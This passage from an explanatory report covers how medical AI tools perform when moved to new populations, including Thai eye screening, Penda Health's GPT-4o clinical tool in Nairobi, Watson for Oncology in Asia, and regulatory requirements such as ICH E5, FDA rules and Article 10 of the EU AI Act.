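Google now licenses the model to partners in India and Thailand. When it announced the licensing, it said the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*, Google Thailand's Jackie Wang (2025) announced a plan for about a million screenings in poorly served Thai communities over 10 years, at no direct cost to patients. MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* quotes Google as saying that it was also working with the Thai health ministry on cost-effectiveness and on how to put the system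 into practice. Yuan and Lee had said that similar questions were open.

In November 2026 the health ministry and the drug company Bayer were still promoting AI retinal screening, for 4 million people, according to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook. The release doesn't specify whose AI the screening would use. These announcements show that the ministry and Google still want the system, but none gives a current rejection rate, so they don't establish whether it now runs smoothly.

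### When the setting is the same for every model

The choice of model matters as well as the setting. When several models are compared on the same photographs, differences in lighting or staffing can't explain the gaps between their results. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7 to 98.7 percent. Among people with no visible disease, false alarm rates ranged from 4.3 to 61.4 percent. Each system's results were similar across ethnic groups, typically within 2 percent.

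In a programme like London's, then, the choice of product can matter far more than anything a nurse does. A clinic in Chiang Mai with a model that already matches specialists might gain more from a faster connection than from a different product. A health service needs local evidence to know which of these situations it is in.

### Fitting an American model to Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. AI Consult, a tool inside Penda's medical records software, uses OpenAI's general language model GPT-4o to check the officers' work as they type. Penda didn't retrain the model for Kenya but adapted nearly everything around it, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary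 Care*.

The instructions sent to the model with each case include a summary of relevant clinical guidelines, information about Penda and examples of good responses. The model answers with green for no concerns, yellow for a warning the clinician can choose to open, or red for a pop-up the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

Many of the changes concerned timing and tone more than medicine. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button for advice. They did so in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice, so the 2025 version runs automatically. Penda first considered triggering it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes an important part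 of the record.

Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but Penda's clinicians would have had to change how they take notes drastically to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed the standard. After feedback from clinicians, it also stopped the tool from requesting tests that the clinics don't have. The best advice for the same patient can differ between a Boston hospital and a Nairobi clinic just because different tests are available. Telling the model which tests are available deals with this type of concept shift.

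After release, Penda's staff followed clinicians at every clinic and saw that the tool was often too slow to be useful. Response times had risen sharply because many clinicians were using it at once, which hadn't happened in testing. Engineers reduced the average response time to less than three seconds.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

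Those results come from March and April 2025. In February, while clinicians were getting used to the tool, the reductions were 6 percent for diagnosis and 4 percent for treatment, and either could have been due to chance. Between the two periods, Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians. It appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help others and showed clinicians how often they left a red alert unresolved. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. The share later fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

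This is good evidence that the setting affects how well a model works, although the margins of error for the two periods overlap. A company that installs the same software in clinics without Penda's coaching may get February's results instead of April's.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the main result. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its employees helped write it. The physicians judged written records, so a clinician who only wrote better notes could have seemed to give better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant,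 and about 60 percent of patients didn't respond.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the tool made patients healthier. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others.

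After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result reversed, with the odds of treatment failure 23 percent lower with AI Consult. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial didn't establish an effect. The reversal probably comes from an uneven mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23 percent of patients in the AI group and 9 percent of the other patients. If treatment was more likely to fail at clinics overrepresented in the AI group, with or without the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

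The tool did improve the records. Reviewers judged whether the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate and the notes thorough in 2,000 visits. The odds of a favorable judgment were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for each of the three. Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92 percent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

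### Why no difference doesn't mean a population gap

The trial took place in Kenya, and nobody ran the same trial with the same tool in American clinics, so the result can't show that the American model performs worse in Kenya than in the United States. An American trial might also have found no difference, because most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough or a fever get better whatever the clinician does.

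The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Under the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. This trial had about 4,700, and it would need even more than 10,800 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. That range rules out a large benefit in these clinics, but a smaller one could still be worthwhile because the tool cost about 4 cents per patient. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

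Other features of the setting may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so they had less room to improve than those at a typical clinic. Clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side and could have learned from each other. The tool also couldn't help patients when clinicians didn't follow its advice.

The experts' ratings suggest that the model's medical knowledge carried over to Kenya fairly well. But the experts reviewed only advice that came with red alerts, so their ratings don't cover problems the model failed to notice. A direct test for a population gap would give the model matched American and Kenyan cases, with the same kind of record for each, and have doctors from both countries judge its advice. Researchers could then see whether the model was worse on Kenyan cases before asking whether clinicians acted on its advice. GPT-4o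 is far behind current models, so a new test might give different answers to both questions.

### Watson for Oncology and the trouble with agreement

Watson for Oncology, an earlier American product that recommended cancer treatments, was used in Asia with less adaptation. IBM trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Hospitals in several Asian countries then checked how often its advice matched their own doctors' decisions. They usually counted a case as a match if Watson listed the doctors' treatment as either "recommended" or "for consideration".

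In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) did this for 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. In *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied 362 patients with seven kinds of cancer.

| Country | Cancer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
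| India | Breast | 93% |
| China | Ovarian | 96% |
| China | Breast, lung | just over 80% |
| China | Rectal | 74% |
| China | Colon, cervical | 64% |
| China | Stomach | 12% |

The Chinese figures come from an average of only about 50 patients per cancer, but chance can't explain a range from 12 to 96 percent. Stomach cancer is much more common in East Asia than in the United States, and doctors there often treat it with S-1, a chemotherapy drug that American regulators haven't approved. A system trained by New York doctors would have been unlikely to suggest it.

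However, it is hard to say what the 12 percent means for patients. Watson's advice may have been worse for them than their doctors' choice, better, or about as good. Watson may also have recommended a treatment that the hospital couldn't get or the patient couldn't afford, which would again be a problem of setting. Only the patients' later health could separate these explanations, and agreement rates don't measure it.

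High agreement is ambiguous too. Suppose Watson and the local doctors each pick the better of two treatments 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in 68 percent of cases. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, but a fifth of patients still get the worse treatment.

The Indian study shows how much the rate of agreement depends on the doctors. At first, Watson and the hospital's cancer specialists agreed in 73 percent of cases. The specialists had made some of their decisions as early as 2014, so in 2016 they reconsidered the cases of disagreement to allow for newer treatments, without knowing which advice was Watson's. Agreement rose to 93 percent, although Watson's advice hadn't changed.

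Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* says that IBM's wider health project was too impractical and inflexible at scale and was eventually sold off in parts. That doesn't settle whether Watson's advice was bad for Asian patients, since a product can fail commercially for many reasons.

### What field observation adds and costs

The Thai and Kenyan cases suggest that stored data can reveal some failures of setting if researchers count every patient instead of only those with usable records. The 15 percent of Thai photographs that were ungradable were a fair indication of the rejections to come. A silent trial would also have exposed the slow uploads. But neither stored data nor a silent trial could have shown nurses losing time on photographs that the system had rejected, or Kenyan clinicians ignoring good advice because it came after they had explained the plan.

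Those discoveries required an observer on site. An observer can follow patients from arrival to treatment, time each step, and ask staff why they overrode or avoided the product. It helps to start observing before the product arrives, because without a record of the old routine, a researcher can't tell whether the product caused a two-hour wait.

Observation is a poor way to measure accuracy. Someone who watches a nurse for a month won't learn which patients with negative results have the disease. Staff may also behave differently in front of a visitor, and a problem with one clinic's lighting may not exist in the next. So observation can't replace the local tests described earlier. A company that had to choose between them for a diagnostic product should usually measure accuracy first, because a smooth routine is no use if the results are wrong.

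Observing a product in use is also slow. Google's researchers needed eight months for 11 clinics, and Penda had the advantage of observing its own staff in its own buildings. A company entering ten countries would need observers who speak each language and clinics willing to host them. Unless the trial is silent, any problems the observers find are already affecting patients, which is why the Thai sites had specialists check every image.

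A company can learn part of this with much less work by asking a clinic's nurses to photograph 100 patients with their own camera, in their usual room and at their usual pace. At the speed of the Thai nurses, this would take a few hours. If the system rejects 20 of the photographs, the true rejection rate is probably between about 13 and 29 percent, which is precise enough to show that the clinic needs a plan for those patients.

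## What regulators require before a product moves to a new population

In most of the cases described so far, a company or hospital decided what to check before a release, but for some products the law sets the requirements. Medicines regulators have dealt with this problem longest. A company must satisfy the regulator in each region before it can sell a medicine there.

### Bridging studies for medicines

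A drug that works in American patients may need a different dose in Japanese patients because of differences in genes, body weight, diet or the other medicines prescribed with it. Regulators therefore used to make companies repeat much of their testing in each new region. In 1998 the regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States endorsed a guideline called E5 to reduce this duplication, working through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the text as *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998).

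Under E5, the regulator first checks whether the company's evidence, wherever it was gathered, meets local standards. It then considers whether the foreign results are likely to hold for local patients. If that is doubtful, the company may have to run a bridging study, an additional study in the new region that makes it possible to apply the foreign results there.

The type of study depends on how sensitive the drug is to "ethnic factors", which include medical practice and diet as well as genes and age. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if the body breaks it down mainly through one enzyme that varies genetically.

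| Situation | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| The drug is not sensitive, and medical practice is similar in both regions | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive, but the populations are similar and doctors have enough experience with related drugs | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and the type of drug is familiar | A controlled study of a short-term effect, such as a change in blood pressure |
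| Medical practice differs, the right dose is in doubt, or the type of drug is unfamiliar | A controlled clinical trial |

If the local study shows that patients respond like the original ones, the regulator can accept the foreign evidence. If they do equally well on a different dose, the regulator can often accept the evidence for use with that dose. If the study doesn't confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company needs further trials. Changing the dose is much like recalibrating an AI model, since in both cases a small local study makes the rest of the evidence usable. A model that still ranked patients well but needed a new cut-off could pass such a test, but the Oxford COVID-19 model could not, because its performance in Hanoi was close to chance.

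For serious side effects that occur in about 1 percent of patients, E5 suggests a study of about 300 people, the same number the rule of three gives.

E5 calls the choice of bridging study "ultimately a matter of judgment". It is also vague about how different a population must be, because a "new region" is wherever the company is applying to sell the drug. The European Union counts as one region, so a drug tested in Finland needs no bridging study for Greece, however much the patients differ. But regulators with little experience of foreign data may request a study for a drug that is unlikely to behave differently in the new region.

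Applying E5 to AI would require a similar account of what makes a model sensitive to a change of population. A model that relies on the make of a scanner or on local treatment habits is an obvious candidate. But drug regulators can draw on decades of pharmacology, while Youssef and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two patient populations are.

### One trial in several regions

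When a company waits for approval in one region before starting a bridging study in another, patients in the second region get the drug later. ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), known as E17, therefore encourages companies to test a drug in several regions at once under a single plan, so that they can apply for approval in all of them at the same time.

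ICH treats region as a stand-in for other causes, many of them unknown. If a drug works better in severe disease and one region has sicker patients, results will differ between regions even though equally sick patients respond the same way in both. This is covariate shift, and the company can recognise it only if the trial records how severe each patient's disease is. ICH recommends identifying such factors in advance and collecting data on them during the trial.

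The company also has to decide how many patients to recruit in each region. Suppose a trial has 1,200 patients, half of whom get the drug, and the smallest of three regions has 5 percent of people with the disease. Recruiting in proportion would give that region 60 patients. If about half of patients recover, the margin of error for the drug's effect there would be about 25 percentage points. Recruiting equally from each region would give it 400 patients and a margin of about 10 points, but finding that many could take too long. ICH recommends a compromise between the two. With 240 patients, for example, the margin would be about 13 points.

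ICH advises against requiring a statistically significant result in every region, because the trial would become impractically large. Each regulator therefore accepts weaker evidence about its own patients in return for an earlier decision. An AI company could copy this approach more cheaply, since a model can score photographs from ten countries in an afternoon, but it would still have to pay for the diagnoses used to check the model's answers.

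### American rules for medical AI

A federal regulation (21 CFR 814.15) lets the FDA approve a high-risk medical device on foreign data alone if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the agency can verify the data. The regulation doesn't specify how to show that foreign data apply.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through a process for moderate-risk products. Under that process, the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance testing to one already on the market. If the older device was tested mainly on one group of patients, a new one could match it and share its weaknesses.

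The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that a company, as a starting point, make sure its validation data "sufficiently represents the intended use (target) population", as quoted by MedTech Dive. The developer of a skin-cancer product for American adults, for example, would need test images from the range of adults who will use it. This is a much weaker standard than a separate test at each hospital, and a product could meet it and still fail at a rural clinic whose patients or cameras are unusual.

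The guidance is still a draft. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version will be a recommendation that doesn't bind companies.

Makers of AI devices must report harmful events after release, as other device makers do. But these reports are a poor way to find a performance gap when failures are slow to appear. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform in use, and in September 2025 the agency asked for advice on how to measure that performance.

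A company can already include a plan for future changes in its application, describe how it will check them, and then make those changes without a new application. This could make local adjustment easier, because a plan could in principle cover recalibrating a model for each hospital.

### Local data in China

China's rules are more explicit about local evidence. In 2018 its regulator, now called the National Medical Products Administration, issued guidelines on accepting overseas trial data for medical devices. Companies have to consider differences in review standards, patients and trial conditions, such as hospital facilities and doctors' skills. If a difference could change the result, the company can run an additional trial in China to address it, much like a bridging study. The guidelines set no numerical limit on acceptable differences.

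In its 2019 review criteria for deep-learning diagnostic software, the regulator also addressed differences within China. It asked companies to hold clinical trials in as many regions as possible, at hospitals other than the main suppliers of their training data. This makes sense for Chinese companies too, because software trained on data from large hospitals in Shanghai might do badly in a county hospital.

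### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends such duties beyond medicine to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the company intends the system to be used on. The data must also reflect the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. The company must identify gaps in its data and work out how to address them.

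High-risk AI systems fall into two main categories. The first, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, including credit scoring. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that European safety rules already cover.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are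 generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling the same system in another member state doesn't obviously count as a significant design change, so an older product might be able to enter a new country without meeting Article 10.

Under Article 42, authorities presume that a company has met the duty on settings if it has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the intended setting. This is nearly circular, because the company still has to know when data reflect a setting. Suppose a lender has 100,000 German loan records and 500 Portuguese ones, and wants to use its model in both countries. Article 10 doesn't specify whether 500 is enough, and it allows a company to meet the requirements with a combination of data sets. It also regulates the data more than the model's results, so a lender with plenty of Portuguese records could comply even if its model made more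 mistakes in Portugal.

Technical standards are supposed to settle such details, and a company that follows them will get a similar presumption. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, attribute the difficulty of writing the standards partly to AI's dependence on data and to immature evaluation methods. The bounds and forecasts described earlier support this explanation, because they fail without warning under concept shift, and regulators could hardly write such methods into a standard.

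The company that makes the system has most of the duties, but its customers have some too. Under Article 26, an organisation that controls the data going into a high-risk system must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A clinic that photographs eyes in a badly lit room could therefore share responsibility for the results.

In March 2026, members of the European Parliament were considering a proposal to free medical devices from most of these duties by moving them to a different part of the Act. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that the devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The final deal kept them under the full rules, which disappointed the device industry (MedTech Europe, *AI Act deal lands*, 2026). This may still change, because a separate proposal would make Europe's device laws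 the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*).

### Consumer apps and chatbots

Article 10 doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. A company can release one in Malta without testing it in Maltese, and its answers may be much worse in Maltese than in English. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that from August 2026 companies have to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot, but customers can't learn from this notice how well the chatbot works. Makers of the large models behind chatbots have separate duties. The same model can come under Article 10 if a company builds it into a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants.

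American rules leave out many health products too. The FDA has no authority over software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, or over some software that gives doctors recommendations and lets them review the reasons for themselves. A tool like Penda's AI Consult might fall into the second category. In 2026 the FDA interpreted these exceptions more broadly, and McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* concludes that more products can now reach the market without FDA review.

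Generative AI sold as a medical device, including chatbots, may eventually get more specific rules. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no such device that the FDA had authorised. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before release and monitor them afterwards. It did so in a discussion paper, which creates no new duties.

Other laws sometimes fill the gap. Online-safety regulators questioned Roblox about its age checks, for example, but only after the company had released them.

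### Do local-testing duties help or harm?

Supporters of requiring local testing can point to products that looked good until someone tested them in a new place. A requirement to test on even a few dozen local patients would probably have kept the Oxford model out of use in Hanoi. Without a requirement, a company has little reason to look for poor results, and a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to demand a test.

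Opponents say that such duties keep useful products from people who need them. E5 was a response to this problem, and it warns that repeating too many trials can delay new treatments and waste money. EFPIA, which represents Europe's drug companies, supports E17 because it expects multi-regional trials to speed up registration worldwide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to the FDA's discussion paper, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the EU's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the Omnibus only postponed the problem.

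Much of this criticism is not about local testing. MedTech Europe wanted companies to meet the AI Act's requirements through existing device law, with one approval process instead of two. A legislature could allow that and still require a test on local patients.

A rough calculation shows when it is worth delaying a release to test the product. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country develop serious eye disease each year and that current examinations find 500 of them. A product that would replace those examinations finds 900 if it works as well as it does in its original country, but only 350 if it doesn't. If the product works well, a six-month delay means 200 more missed cases. If it doesn't, releasing it untested means 150 more missed cases a year, or 450 if nobody notices for three years. Using the three-year figure, and assuming the test reliably detects a bad product, a six-month test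 prevents more missed cases than it causes if the chance of failure is above about 31 percent. For a one-month test, which causes only about 33 missed cases, the threshold is about 7 percent.

Where nobody gets an examination now, however, a long compulsory study is hard to defend. Even the bad product would find 350 people who would otherwise be missed, although it would falsely reassure the other 650. A short study that warns staff about missed cases still makes sense.

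Requirements to test locally can also protect local companies from competition, because a domestic company usually has local data already, while a foreign one has to buy or collect them. Restrictions on moving data, like those Tesla faced in China, add to the foreign company's disadvantage. Motives are hard to prove, but it is easy to check whether a rule applies to domestic products too, gives credit for relevant foreign evidence, and requires new data only on differences that could plausibly matter. A rule meant to protect patients should meet all three conditions. E5 meets the second and third on paper, though regulators keep enough discretion to ask for more than they need.

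The countries that would benefit most from such rules may be the least able to enforce them. The AI Act protects people in Europe, and a European company that sells a skin-diagnosis app in Uganda has no duty under Article 10 to collect Ugandan images. A regulator with few staff could ask every applicant for results on a shared local test set like the one described earlier. WHO's protocol for tuberculosis software could serve as a model, although it is only advice.
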